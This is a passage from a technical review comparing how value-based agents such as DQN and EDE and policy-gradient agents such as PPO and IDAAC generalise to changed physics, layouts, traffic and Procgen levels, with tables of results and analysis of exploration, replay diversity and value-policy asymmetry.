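PPO has the higher mean in all six transfers, but this supports the usual claim less than it seems to. Both algorithms failed in the four transfers to or from PyBullet. PPO's lead in those four is statistically clear, but its best mean was 25.5 out of 200, and an agent that pushes at random in the Gym version typically lasts about 20 steps.

Transfer worked only between Gym and ODE, and only partly. With 100 seeds, the standard error of each mean is a tenth of the standard deviation in the table. From Gym to ODE, PPO led by 8.7 points, but that difference has a standard error of about 6.5 and could easily be due to chance. From ODE to Gym, the two algorithms tied.

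PPO had also learned the task much better in training. It scored almost the maximum in every engine it trained in, while DQN averaged between 93 and 126. Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro did not tune the settings, and they took DQN from a different code base than the other algorithms. In the move from ODE to Gym, PPO lost 77 points and DQN gained 5, so the generalisation gap would again be misleading. A fairer comparison would include only the DQN agents that had mastered the task in their own training engine. With 100 agents per engine, there should be enough of them.

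Transfer from ODE to Gym also varied widely across seeds. Nearly all the PPO agents trained in ODE scored close to 200 there, but the standard deviation of their scores rose from 9.5 in ODE to 66.2 in Gym. Most still balanced the pole for the full 200 steps, while others dropped it early. A developer therefore couldn't predict from high training scores which PPO agents would transfer. About half of the DQN agents trained in ODE came close to 200 in Gym.

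Mohammed and Valdenegro-Toro think the failures most likely come from differences in how the engines implement the dynamics, but they didn't isolate a cause. Changing the engine can alter the agent's observations as well as the physics. In Ant, a four-legged robot they tested with other algorithms, most of the variables the agent observes in the PyBullet version are dummies. The engine tests therefore don't fit clearly on the scale from interpolation to extrapolation.

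The same study also compares PPO with DDPG instead of DQN, and here the training returns are better matched. DDPG is an off-policy method for continuous actions. Like DQN, it learns action values from a replay buffer, but it also trains a second network to output the action with the highest value. On a double pendulum in the MuJoCo engine, DDPG scored 1,762 and PPO 1,709. When the agents moved to PyBullet, DDPG fell to 401 and PPO only to 1,141. In the opposite direction, both scores fell sharply, to 112 for DDPG and 95 for PPO. DDPG differs from PPO in several ways, and the result doesn't show which of them explains PPO's smaller drop in the move to PyBullet. Over all their tasks, the researchers concluded that the success of a transfer depends on the task and its implementation, not on the algorithm.

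Changed dynamics don't always lower the return. In *Look Around!* (2024), Bono, Madan and colleagues added random noise to the transition probabilities of simplified versions of PacMan, Pong and Breakout. Their agents used Q-learning and SARSA, two value-based methods, with a table of values instead of a neural network. In several cases, agents trained without noise did better in the noisy game than agents trained in it. This tended to happen when both had explored much the same situations and actions. The score of an agent trained on the variant is therefore not always an upper limit for agents trained elsewhere.

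### Five kinds of change in one grid

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) compares DQN, A2C and PPO under five separate changes to the same task. The agent crosses a 30 by 30 grid with ten obstacles and sees only the area around it. Each agent trained for 250 episodes before one of the changes was made and for another 150 afterwards, so the experiment measures adaptation, not zero-shot generalisation.

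Just before the change, DQN reached the goal in 96% of episodes and PPO in 73%. The table shows the average success rate over the 150 episodes after the change. It also shows an adaptation score from 0 to 1, which combines performance before and after the change, final performance, and speed of recovery. All figures are means of five runs.

| Change | DQN, success | PPO, success | DQN, score | PPO, score |
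|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles start to move | 80% | 46% | 0.84 | 0.39 |
| Rewards change size | 75% | 68% | 0.66 | 0.54 |
| Agent's view shifts by one cell | 44% | 76% | 0.53 | 0.73 |
| Agent starts from another side | 55% | 59% | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Network outputs are rounded | 87% | 81% | 0.76 | 0.78 |

DQN adapted much better than PPO when the obstacles began to move, but PPO adapted much better when the view shifted. Testing only one of these changes would have made one algorithm look clearly better overall. Wibowo and colleagues caution that several of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

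PPO was also still learning the original task when the view shifted. Its average success rate was slightly higher afterwards, probably more because it continued to learn than because it tolerated the new view.

The researchers also report the immediate effect of each change, before the agents could learn from it. This should be a zero-shot measure, but they appear to have calculated it from a running average over 50 episodes. One failed episode can lower such an average by at most 0.02, and none of the reported changes is larger than that. The figures are therefore almost no evidence of how DQN and PPO would have performed without further training.

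### The lava task

In an older zero-shot test, *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) trained Rainbow and A2C to reach a goal by crossing a bridge over lava, then tested them with the bridge one cell higher or lower. The agents trained on a single layout, so they had no chance to learn that the bridge could move. Leike and colleagues ran 20 seeds of each algorithm for a million steps and discarded the worst quarter, because A2C was prone to unstable runs.

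Rainbow's average return in the test was −72.5 and A2C's was −78.5. Both methods failed, so the six-point difference is no reason to prefer either. Some agents ran straight into the lava, and others bumped into the same wall for the whole episode. The experiment didn't include PPO.

Leike and colleagues describe two kinds of policy that would succeed. One detects where the lava is and steers around it. The other stays as far from the lava as possible, so that a small shift does no harm. Training on a fixed layout favours neither over a memorised route. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026), language model agents also did very badly on this task at first, but after reinforcement learning their validation returns rose along with their training returns.

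The learning rule did matter in another task from the 2017 suite, although that task involves no new variant. A flask of whisky gives the agent 5 points but makes nearly all its later moves random, which delays a reward of 50. Rainbow learned to drink the whisky because its targets are calculated as if the best action will always follow. When Leike and colleagues changed only the targets, basing them on the action the agent took next, the agent learned to avoid the flask. This change replaced off-policy learning with on-policy learning, but both agents were value-based.

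Average returns can hide how an agent fails, because running into lava and stalling harmlessly both lower the average, although the first is much worse. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019) therefore reports two separate figures for its own lava grids, the share of new layouts the agent solves and the share that end in lava. A driving test also needs to separate dangerous failures from harmless ones.

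### New roads and traffic

Driver Dojo, a driving simulator, builds road layouts at random and fills them with cars whose drivers differ in traits such as pushiness and attentiveness. In *Driver Dojo*, Rietsch, Huang and colleagues (2022) used it to compare PPO with two value-based agents. One was a DQN with some of Rainbow's additions. The other was FQF, which resembles QR-DQN but also learns which quantiles to estimate.

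Each agent trained for a million steps on either 100 or 10,000 scenarios, choosing lanes and speeds while a controller steered. The researchers then tested it on unseen scenarios from the same generator, so this tests interpolation. They report 2,000 test scenarios in the text but 100 in a figure caption. In the table, "completed" is the percentage of test runs in which the car reached its destination, and "crashed" is the percentage that ended in a crash. The remaining runs ended because time ran out or the car left its route.

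| Scenario | Agent | 100 training scenarios: completed | Crashed | 10,000 training scenarios: completed | Crashed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundabout | DQN | 38.0 | 31.1 | 37.6 | 33.7 |
| Roundabout | PPO | 43.6 | 35.7 | 37.7 | 33.7 |
| Roundabout | FQF | 34.0 | 21.8 | 43.1 | 23.8 |
| Intersection | DQN | 59.1 | 21.3 | 34.9 | 53.9 |
| Intersection | PPO | 56.1 | 23.9 | 43.6 | 34.7 |
| Intersection | FQF | 55.9 | 16.3 | 51.2 | 18.5 |
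| Highway entry | DQN | 83.1 | 1.9 | 46.5 | 6.4 |
| Highway entry | PPO | 75.1 | 14.6 | 70.7 | 18.1 |
| Highway entry | FQF | 29.9 | 10.5 | 31.8 | 11.4 |

Whether DQN or PPO did better depended on the number of training scenarios. After training on 100 scenarios, PPO completed more roundabouts, while DQN completed more intersections and highway entries. After training on 10,000, PPO no longer led on roundabouts, but it led by 9 points on intersections and 24 on highway entries.

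On highway entries, PPO completed far more runs than DQN after both had trained on 10,000 scenarios, but it crashed almost three times as often. Nearly half of DQN's runs ended with neither a crash nor an arrival. A developer who considers a crash serious and a timeout minor might prefer DQN despite its low completion rate.

FQF's results don't fit a simple division between value-based and policy-gradient methods either. It had the lowest crash rate on roundabouts and intersections with both training sets, and after training on 10,000 scenarios it completed more of both than PPO. However, it did worst on highway entries.

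More training scenarios usually made the test results worse, the opposite of what happened on Procgen. Rietsch and colleagues suspect that the networks were too small for so much variety and that the updates became noisy. Short training may have contributed, since a million steps over 10,000 scenarios is an average of only 100 steps, or 20 seconds of driving, per scenario. Rietsch and colleagues published rates only for the test, so it's unclear how well the agents learned the training scenarios.

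Each result comes from two training runs, too few by the standard of the earlier checklist for judging a study. In the original tables, DQN and PPO also have identical crash rates of 33.71% on roundabouts, and PPO has the same completion rate of 43.63% in two scenarios. These repeated values may be coincidences or copying errors. If the repeated completion rate is an error, it could affect PPO's only lead with 100 scenarios. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the ranking is unstable than that either algorithm drives better.

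### Traffic signals and computer networks

Traffic signals suit these tests because demand at a junction changes from day to day. *LightSim* (2026) trained DQN and PPO separately to control a single simulated junction, with five seeds and 100,000 steps. The average reward per step was −5.23 for DQN, −6.89 for PPO and −13.94 for a fixed timetable, where values closer to zero mean shorter queues. These scores come from the conditions the agents trained in, so they don't measure generalisation. In a separate test at three levels of demand, DQN beat two conventional controllers at every level.

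*Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) tested a trained PPO policy, without retraining, with traffic raised and lowered by 15%. With more traffic, the average delay over five seeds was 29.4 seconds per vehicle under PPO, 46.8 under a controller that reacts to waiting cars, and 52.1 under fixed timing. With less traffic, the delays were 26.3, 35.8 and 43.3 seconds. PPO therefore kept its advantage under a moderate change in demand. The comparison is with conventional controllers, though, and a DQN agent might have performed just as well.

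The variety of the training traffic may matter more than the choice of algorithm. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning based Adaptive Traffic Signal Control* (2026), a controller trained on one pattern of journeys did well on similar patterns but worse when demand was very different. A controller trained on diverse patterns outperformed conventional signals even then.

*NASimJax* (2026) describes a simulator in which agents practise breaking into computer networks to find their weaknesses. On networks of the same density as in training, the value-based method PQN solved about 37% and PPO about 15%, with five seeds each. The developers then tested transfer to networks of other densities, but only with PPO and a version of it with memory. They left PQN out because two of the training schemes they wanted to study were designed for on-policy methods, so they did not test whether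 its lead holds at other densities.

Five seeds in one simulator are enough to show that a controller tolerates a particular change, such as 15% more cars at a given junction, but not how it would handle another junction, a blocked lane or faulty sensors. A useful next step for the traffic studies would be to freeze trained DQN and PPO controllers and run both on the same altered demand. This would take little extra computation because neither would need retraining.

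## Experiments that isolate the cause

Benchmark and simulator studies compare whole agents, which differ in their data, targets, exploration and much else. A few researchers have changed only one or two of these parts at a time, mostly in environments small enough to follow step by step. Their results suggest that generalisation depends more on the variety of an agent's experience, and perhaps on how far back each reward is credited, than on whether the agent learns values or a policy.

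### A grid with a new starting corner

Jiang and colleagues used a five-by-five grid without walls. In training, the agent always starts in one corner, and the goal is four moves away at the other end of the same edge. In the test, the agent starts in the corner diagonally opposite the goal, eight moves away. Reaching the goal gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, every other move gives −0.04, and the episode stops after at most 250 moves. The best possible return is therefore 1.88 in training and 1.72 in the test. An agent that never reaches the goal gets −10, so a few bad runs can lower an average greatly.

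The agents used tables instead of neural networks, with a separate entry for each action in each square. Updating one entry leaves the others unchanged, and the agent has no picture to interpret. It can do well from the test corner only if it passed through that part of the grid in training and learned from those visits. The best training route runs straight along the edge, so it gives the agent no reason to go there.

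Jiang and colleagues compared four methods:

- **ε-greedy Q-learning** uses DQN's one-step targets and random moves, without a network or replay buffer.
- **Policy gradient** adjusts the action probabilities after each complete episode and includes an entropy bonus.
- **Sarsa(λ)** is value-based but on-policy. It also makes ε-greedy moves, and it passes each surprise back along the whole trajectory with shrinking weights.
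- **Q-learning with count-based exploration** takes the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + c √(ln t / N(s, a)),

where t is the number of steps so far, N(s, a) is the number of times the agent has taken action a in square s, and c sets the size of the bonus.

For each method, the researchers tried ten values of the setting that controls exploration, with 100 trials per value and 1,000 episodes per trial. In the test, every agent took its top-ranked action. ε-greedy Q-learning did worst and varied most from trial to trial, although it had quickly learned the best route from the training corner. Policy gradient did better, and Sarsa(λ) did better still on average. Q-learning with count-based exploration did best. It reliably found the shortest route from the test corner and varied much less than Sarsa(λ).

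Value-based methods thus took first, second and last place. A general weakness in learning values can't explain that order.

### Exploration and whole-trajectory updates

The two forms of Q-learning differ only in how they explore, so their comparison is the cleanest in the experiment. The amount of exploration doesn't explain the difference in their results, because both explored heavily at their best settings. The best ε was 0.9, which makes nine moves in ten random. The best c was 45. After 10,000 steps spread evenly over the grid's 100 combinations of square and action, this would make each bonus about 14, seven times the reward for reaching the goal.

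The two kinds of exploration lead to different parts of the grid. An agent that moves at random starts every episode in the same corner and often reaches the nearby goal before it reaches the far side of the grid. The count-based bonus grows for moves the agent has rarely tried, so it draws the agent towards squares it has rarely visited.

Sarsa(λ) and policy gradient had no such bonus, yet both beat ε-greedy Q-learning. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to whole-trajectory updates, which carry the goal's reward back to the first move in the same episode, whereas one-step updates carry it back only one move at a time. The agent can therefore learn something useful from a single lucky visit to a remote square.

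This explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Sarsa(λ) differs from Q-learning by using both on-policy targets and whole trajectories, and Jiang and colleagues kept λ at 0.9 throughout. Running Sarsa(λ) with λ at 0, 0.5 and 0.9 would separate the effects of these two differences.

The learning rate may also have made one-step updates look worse. The rate was 0.05 divided by the square root of the time step, so after 10,000 steps each update moved an estimate only 0.05% of the way to its target. In a grid with no randomness, a much higher rate would be safe and would spread the reward to earlier states faster.

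Jiang and colleagues chose each method's setting by its test return, which inflates the results of all four methods. The best ε was also the highest value they tried, so entirely random exploration might have done even better.

### A windy grid

Jiang and colleagues repeated the changed-dynamics experiment on a seven-by-seven grid. The agent starts in the same square in training and testing, but in testing a gust of wind has a 40% chance of blowing it two squares sideways. The results for policy gradient and the two forms of Q-learning resembled those on the smaller grid, with lower and more variable returns for all three.

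Wind changes the physics, but here it mainly pushes the agent into squares that the best training route avoids. An agent that has explored those squares can walk back from them. That experience would help less if the wind made a previously safe route too risky, because the agent would then need a different plan.

### How EDE works

An agent that learns from images can't simply count its visits to each state, because it rarely sees exactly the same image twice. EDE, the value-based agent that did well on Procgen, replaces the count with a measure of how much several value estimates disagree. Jiang and colleagues built it from QR-DQN in five steps.

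1. **Quantile heads.** A head is a small network that turns image features into values. For each action, it outputs 200 quantiles of the return.
2. **An ensemble.** Five heads share one image network. They start from different random weights and train on different batches from the replay buffer. In each update, only one randomly chosen head also adjusts the image network, which would otherwise train faster than the heads.
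3. **Two kinds of uncertainty.** Epistemic uncertainty is what more data would remove, and aleatoric uncertainty is randomness that remains however much data the agent collects. EDE estimates them separately.
4. **An exploration bonus.** The agent adds a bonus for epistemic uncertainty to each action's value and takes the action with the highest total.
5. **Different bonuses.** Sixty-four copies of the agent collect data in parallel, each with a bonus of a different size.

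For step 3, let θᵢⱼ be the value that head i gives to quantile j, let θ̄ⱼ be the average of that quantile over the M heads, and let Q be the average of θ̄ⱼ over the N quantiles. Then

σ²(epistemic) = (1 / NM) Σⱼ Σᵢ (θᵢⱼ − θ̄ⱼ)²

σ²(aleatoric) = (1 / N) Σⱼ (θ̄ⱼ − Q)².

The epistemic part measures disagreement between heads about the same quantile. The aleatoric part measures the spread of returns that the heads predict on average. Here is an example with two heads and two quantiles:

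| Action | Head 1 | Head 2 | Q | Epistemic | Aleatoric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 and 1 | 0 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Right | 0.2 and 0.2 | 0.8 and 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.09 | 0 |

Both heads predict that going left leads randomly to one of two outcomes, so the agent would learn little from trying it again. Their estimates of the value of going right differ, and another attempt would help resolve the difference.

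Step 4 takes the action with the highest Q + φσ(epistemic). With φ = 1, right scores 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8 and left scores 0.5. A bonus for total uncertainty would reverse the choice, because left would score 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.0.

When an agent trains on many levels, the same image can lead to different returns in different levels, and the agent can't always tell which level it is in. An agent with a bonus for total uncertainty may therefore keep revisiting such images without learning anything new.

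Step 5 deals with forgetting. Once EDE plays the training levels well, it rarely sees some situations, and its network may lose what it learned about them. On Procgen, φ is 30 and each copy multiplies it by a different factor, so the bonus ranges from about 0.5 times the epistemic uncertainty in the least exploratory copy to 18 times in the most exploratory. The copies' combined data therefore keep some variety even late in training.

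### What the ablations show

An ablation removes or replaces one part of an agent to find out how much that part contributes. Jiang and colleagues tested the following agents on unseen Procgen levels, with five runs per game:

| Agent | How it explores | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrapped DQN | Each copy follows one of five value heads for a whole episode | Worse than DQN |
| DQN with an uncertainty bonus | Bonus for total uncertainty | Worse than DQN |
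| QR-DQN | Random moves | Better than DQN |
| QR-DQN with varied random moves | A different ε for each copy | Worse than QR-DQN with an epistemic bonus |
| QR-DQN with an epistemic bonus | The same bonus for every copy | Better than QR-DQN |
| EDE | Epistemic bonus of a different size for each copy | Best of all |

Bootstrapped DQN and DQN with an uncertainty bonus did worse on Procgen than DQN with simple random moves, although both compete well on Atari. Jiang and colleagues' explanation is that neither method separates epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty. They tested this more directly by giving QR-DQN a bonus for total uncertainty instead of epistemic uncertainty, and its returns were much lower on both training and test levels. Since only the bonus changed, this is good evidence that the direction of exploration matters on Procgen as well as in the small grid.

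Other ways of exploring helped less than EDE. Repeating a random move several times in a row improved QR-DQN only slightly. Adjustable noise inside the network, as in Rainbow, did best among the alternatives. However, none of them was significantly better than the others on the interquartile mean, so their order is uncertain.

The ablations don't show how much averaging contributes by itself. EDE averages five heads when it chooses an action, which could make its values more accurate even if it explored at random. Jiang and colleagues don't report an agent with five quantile heads and ε-greedy exploration, which would isolate this effect.

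The ensemble also makes EDE slower than QR-DQN. On one graphics processor, each algorithm step took 0.34 seconds for EDE with five heads, 0.23 with three, and 0.14 for QR-DQN. Three heads performed about as well as five in a smaller test with one run on each of eight games, so much of the extra time may be avoidable.

### Two explanations that fared badly

Jiang and colleagues also tested two other reasons why DQN might trail PPO on Procgen. One was that DQN might learn each level more slowly, and small delays could add up over 200 levels. To test this, they trained both algorithms on a single level of each game. Over three runs, DQN and PPO had similar average scores, and DQN usually learned slightly faster. The comparison covers only the ten games in which both scored above 0.5, so it can't rule out slow learning in the other six.

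The other possible cause of DQN's poor performance is that its input doesn't identify the level being played. One-step targets rely on the current observation containing everything that matters for the future, while returns measured over a whole trajectory rely on this less. The researchers gave the value network the number of the current level as an extra input. This didn't improve even DQN's returns on the training levels, where the number should have helped most.

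DQN can therefore learn individual levels well but still struggle to learn many at once. This makes exploration across levels a more likely cause, though there may be others, such as how value networks learn features.

### Habits that on-policy agents form

*Bad Habits* (Suau, Spaan and Oliehoek, 2023) compared PPO with DQN and found that on-policy learning hurt generalisation. As an on-policy agent settles on one route, its training data contain little else, so facts that only happen to go together on that route look like reliable rules. The grid results might suggest instead that on-policy learning helps, since Sarsa(λ) and policy gradient both beat ε-greedy Q-learning.

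In the Frozen T-Maze, the agent sees a green or purple signal in the first cell and must reach the goal of the same colour at the far end. The reward is 1 for the right goal, −1 for the wrong one and −0.1 for each step. The agent learns to take the upper row after a green signal and the lower row after a purple one. It can then choose the goal from its row, without remembering the signal. In the test, a patch of ice moves the agent to the other row, so an agent that relies on its row heads for the wrong goal.

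Suau and colleagues call this policy confounding. Let Φ(s) be the part of the state that the agent uses. The policy π confounds it if, for some state and action,

R^π(Φ(s), a) ≠ R^π(do(Φ(s)), a),

or if the same mismatch occurs in predictions of the next state. The left side is the reward in situations the policy normally reaches. The "do" on the right means setting Φ(s) by intervention and allowing every state that fits it, including states the policy never visits. At the green goal, the trained agent always receives 1. If someone placed the agent there regardless of the signal, the reward could be 1 or −1.

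The researchers used two other small environments:

- In **Key2Door**, the agent picks up a key at the start of a corridor and opens a door at the end. In the test, it starts near the door without the key, in a cell where it has always had the key before.
- In **Diversion**, the agent sees its row and column. The best route stays in the top row, so the agent can ignore the row until a sign forces it into the bottom one.

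In all three environments, with ten runs each, PPO's test return rose and then fell as the agent committed to one route. DQN kept playing optimally in both the training and test versions long after it had learned the best route.

Suau and colleagues also tested how PPO used the signal in the T-Maze. They switched the signal's colour in the agent's memory and measured how much the agent's action probabilities changed. After 10,000 steps, the switch had a large effect near the goals, which showed that the agent had learned to use the signal at the junction. By 100,000 steps, this effect had disappeared, and the signal affected the agent's action probabilities only in the first cell.

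### Buffer size and added noise

Suau and colleagues tested whether replay caused the difference by changing only the size of DQN's replay buffer, from 100,000 steps to 10,000. With the smaller buffer, DQN's test return fell after the initial exploration, much as PPO's had.

DQN stopped making random moves after 20,000 steps in these experiments. At step 100,000, the large buffer still held all of that varied early experience, while the small one held only recent trips along the preferred route. Off-policy learning therefore helps only while the stored data remain varied.

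The researchers also added variety in other ways. In the T-Maze, DQN did well even with a small buffer if it kept making random moves 10% of the time. PPO's test return stopped falling when the environment replaced 20% of its actions with random ones. Noise helped in Diversion too, but not in Key2Door, perhaps because a few random moves are not enough to bring the agent to the door without the key.

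These results seem to conflict with those of Jiang and colleagues, in which off-policy Q-learning with ε-greedy exploration did worst. But that Q-learning agent had no replay buffer, so it used each step only once. It also stored its values in a table, which can't drop the signal from its calculations as a network can. Suau and colleagues note that ordinary tables avoid the risk of policy confounding for this reason. Varied experience helps whether an agent fails because it never learned about part of the environment, as in the five-by-five grid, or because it learned a relevant fact and later discarded it, as in the T-Maze.

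Suau and colleagues caution that their environments are teaching examples and leave open how common the problem is in realistic ones. *Breaking Habits* (2025), a later paper on the advantage function, cites several studies that report forms of the problem elsewhere. In one, agents used background clouds or a game's timer as cues for when to act. The problem might also explain why DQN's scores on altered Freeway roads rose and then fell during training, since a buffer of a million steps covers only a fraction of such a run. Training the same agents with buffers of several sizes would show whether this is the reason.

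### More varied data for DQN

A replay buffer can be large and still contain mostly similar steps. Weltevrede, Spaan and Böhmer (2023), in *The Role of Diverse Replay for Generalisation in Reinforcement Learning*, therefore kept the buffer's size fixed and changed how much DQN explored. The agent moved through four small rooms to a goal. It trained from 40 starting situations, which differed in the agent's position and direction and in the positions of the goal and doorways.

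The researchers tested each agent on two sets of 40 new situations. One set changed only the agent's position and direction, so the agent could have reached those situations during training. The other also changed the doorways, which the agent can't move, so it could never have encountered those situations during training.

DQN trained for 500,000 steps with a replay buffer that kept every step. The share of random moves fell from 100% to 1% over the first 50,000, 100,000, 200,000, 300,000 or 500,000 steps, depending on the run. Over 100 runs, slower declines led to higher returns on both test sets, while training returns hardly changed. Agents with similar training returns therefore performed differently in new situations because of data they didn't need for the training task.

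In a longer run of a million steps, test returns began to fall after exploration ended, because ordinary replay drew more and more near-identical steps. Weltevrede and colleagues then made DQN sample each distinct state-action pair in its buffer with equal probability, however often it had occurred. With this change, test returns kept improving and ended higher than with ordinary replay, although training returns were slightly worse.

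The benefit came mainly through the features the network had learned. When the researchers froze the early layers and retrained the rest on narrow data, agents whose earlier training was more varied still did better in new situations. Exploration also helped in the tabular experiments, which had no learned features, so it seems to help in more than one way.

### Exploration before each PPO episode

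PPO discards old data, so a larger buffer can't help it. In *Explore-Go*, Weltevrede, Spaan and colleagues (2024) instead varied where PPO's episodes effectively begin. A separate policy first explores for a random number of steps. PPO takes over where that policy stops and learns only from the steps that follow.

The first experiment used a cross-shaped grid with the goal in the centre. Each of the four training tasks starts at the end of a different arm and has its own background colour. Along the best routes, the colour predicts the right move perfectly, so PPO can learn "red means down" and ignore the agent's position. Extra moves connect the ends of neighbouring arms, so an exploring agent can visit all four arms under the same colour.

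Across 100 runs, ordinary PPO learned the training tasks almost perfectly but often failed when the background had a new colour. With up to eight random moves at the start of each episode, PPO learned more slowly, reached a similar training return and did significantly better on new colours. The learning algorithm was the same in both cases, so the improvement came from the wider range of starting points.

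The results on Procgen were much weaker. The exploring policy there was a second PPO agent that earned rewards for finding unfamiliar images and acted for up to 200 steps per episode. With five runs per game, Weltevrede and colleagues found no significant difference in test returns in 11 of the 16 games. The method seemed to help in bigfish, plunder and starpilot and to hurt slightly in chaser and ninja.

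In the three games where exploration seemed to help PPO, other objects move by themselves, so even an agent that explores poorly reaches new situations. The researchers suspect that their exploring agent was too weak for the other games. PPO also had less data to learn from, because the exploration steps counted towards its training budget. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether better exploration would help PPO on Procgen as much as it helped QR-DQN.

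### Causes with and without a direct test

| Possible cause | What researchers changed | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of exploration | The exploration bonus in Q-learning and QR-DQN | Large effect on new starts and new Procgen levels | No equivalent test with PPO |
| Variety of stored data | Buffer size, amount of exploration and replay method in DQN | Clear effect | Small grids only |
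| Variety of on-policy data | Random actions and exploration before PPO's episodes | Clear effect in most of the small grids, little in most Procgen games | Weak exploring agent on Procgen |
| Whole-trajectory updates | Sarsa(λ) in place of Q-learning | Better average test return | On-policy targets changed at the same time |
| On-policy or off-policy learning | PPO in place of DQN | DQN better in three grids | Almost everything else changed too |
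| Learning values or a policy | No separate test | Unknown | |

Researchers have directly changed exploration and the variety of training data, and both affect performance on new variants. The evidence that whole-trajectory updates also affect it is weaker. None of these experiments compares learning values with learning a policy while keeping everything else the same.

An experimenter could start with the five-by-five grid, recording one set of trajectories that covers all of it and training both a table of values and a table of action preferences on whole-trajectory returns from that data. The preference table would need a correction because the data came from another policy. If the two tables still led to different behaviour when started from the test corner, exploration couldn't be the reason. Repeating the comparison with neural networks and incomplete coverage would test whether either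 kind of learning generalises better to what the data don't cover.

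## Theoretical reasons for a difference

Experiments have not yet shown whether learning values in itself makes an agent do worse on new variants than learning a policy. Researchers have offered three theoretical reasons why it might. Values depend on more details of a level than actions do, bootstrapped targets may lead a network to memorise, and an agent that always takes the action it ranks highest does badly when it can't tell which variant it faces. Each reason has some support, but each also applies partly to PPO.

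### Values need more detail than actions

Suppose two levels of a platform game open with the same layout, and the best move in both is to go right. The goal gives a reward of 10 and is 20 steps away in one level and 60 in the other. With γ = 0.99, the opening position is worth 10 × 0.99²⁰ = 8.18 in the shorter level and 10 × 0.99⁶⁰ = 5.47 in the longer one. A network that predicts these values accurately has to distinguish the two openings, although a policy doesn't need to. Since the goal is off the screen, the network has to use some other detail, such as the colour of the background.

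Raileanu and Fergus (2021), in *Decoupling Value and Policy for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, call this the policy–value representation asymmetry. In their example from the Procgen platform game ninja, a PPO agent finished one level in 24 steps and another in 50. The agent gave the shorter level a higher value, although the openings of the two levels differed only in their colours and background patterns. Learning to associate black backgrounds with high values does not help on new levels, and it may do harm if the policy relies on the same features.

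Raileanu and Fergus also tracked PPO's value estimates through one ninja level. For an agent trained on 200 levels, the estimates rose almost linearly as the agent approached the goal, which suggests that it had memorised how many steps remained. The estimates of an agent trained on 10,000 levels did not show this pattern.

Across six PPO agents trained on 200 to 10,000 levels, those trained on more levels had both higher test returns and larger errors in their value estimates. This is weak evidence for the argument, because training on more levels makes values harder to fit and also directly improves generalisation. Test returns and value errors could therefore rise together even if fitting values did not harm generalisation.

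### How IDAAC separates policy from value

One remedy is to give the policy and the value function separate networks, but earlier experiments had found that this made training much worse. Raileanu and Fergus explain that the policy's gradients alone are too sparse and noisy for learning good image features. They therefore built DAAC (decoupled advantage actor-critic), in which one network learns the policy and predicts advantages, while another learns the values needed to calculate those advantages.

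Advantages vary less with the length of a level than values do. A move that wastes one step lowers the return from 8.18 to 8.10 in the shorter level and from 5.47 to 5.42 in the longer one. The values at the start of the two levels differ by 2.71, but these reductions differ by only about 0.03, so a network can predict advantages fairly well without telling the levels apart.

IDAAC (invariant decoupled advantage actor-critic) keeps both networks and adds a third, called a discriminator, that compares the policy network's features for two observations from the same episode. It estimates the probability D that the first observation came earlier. The policy network's image layers then train to reduce

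−½ log D − ½ log(1 − D),

which is lowest at D = ½, when the discriminator can only guess. This removes information about progress through the episode, and so about how many steps remain.

Raileanu and Fergus tested these agents in Procgen's easy mode with ten runs per game. The scores below are relative to PPO's. PPG, also derived from PPO, trains the policy and value function mostly separately but still lets value gradients change the policy network.

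| Agent | Training levels | Unseen levels |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 100 | 100 |
| PPG | 144.5 | 152.2 |
| DAAC | 131.0 | 162.3 |
| IDAAC | 132.2 | 163.7 |

PPG learned the training levels best but did worse than DAAC on unseen ones, as expected from the argument. The discriminator in IDAAC added only 1.4 points, less than the variation between runs, so nearly all of IDAAC's gain over PPO came from the changes already in DAAC.

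Two games account for much of that gain. In Jiang and colleagues' results for each game, IDAAC scored 18.5 on new bigfish levels against PPO's 3.7, and its relative lead in plunder was almost as large. In the other 14 games, its test return was about a third higher than PPO's on average. The separate tuning for each game may also have helped.

To find out which change mattered, Raileanu and Fergus tested two partial versions of DAAC on four games. One kept the separate value network but made the policy network predict values instead of advantages. The other used a single network for the policy, values and advantages. Both did worse than DAAC on unseen levels, which is good evidence that value training can harm a policy through shared features. But they also did worse on the training levels, so overfitting may not be the whole explanation. Raileanu and Fergus acknowledge having no firm theoretical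 argument for why predicting advantages improves generalisation.

### What this means for DQN

Jiang and colleagues point out that DQN can't use the same remedy of giving the values a separate network, because it uses those values to choose its actions.

But DQN only needs to rank the actions correctly. If its network couldn't distinguish the two levels, its best predictions would be the averages, 6.83 for going right and 6.76 for wasting a step. Both numbers would be wrong by more than 1 in either level, yet the agent would still go right.

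DQN's loss measures how accurate its value estimates are, not whether they rank the moves correctly. In this example, ignoring the difference between the levels produces an average squared error of about 1.8, while giving the two moves the same value would add only about 0.001. Reducing the loss therefore depends much more on learning features that identify the level than on ordering the moves correctly. This strongly encourages DQN to memorise levels, although it could act well without doing so.

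Distributional methods reduce the pressure to use the background. C51 or QR-DQN could predict that the opening leads to a return of either 8.18 or 5.47, with equal probability, without relying on the background to decide which. Jiang and colleagues found that QR-DQN did better than DQN on Procgen, which is consistent with this explanation, although better exploration brought larger gains.

PPO has the same problem whenever its policy and value function share a network, as they usually do in games played from images. All the evidence of harm in Raileanu and Fergus's study comes from PPO and related algorithms. The asymmetry is therefore a strong reason to expect DAAC to beat PPO, but a weaker reason to expect PPO to beat DQN.

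### Bootstrapped targets learn differences first

DQN's targets could also affect generalisation in levels of equal length. The proposed mechanism is interference, in which an update for one state changes the predictions for another. A network needs some interference to generalise, whereas a table of values has none. But interference can also make training unstable, because raising an estimate may also raise its target.

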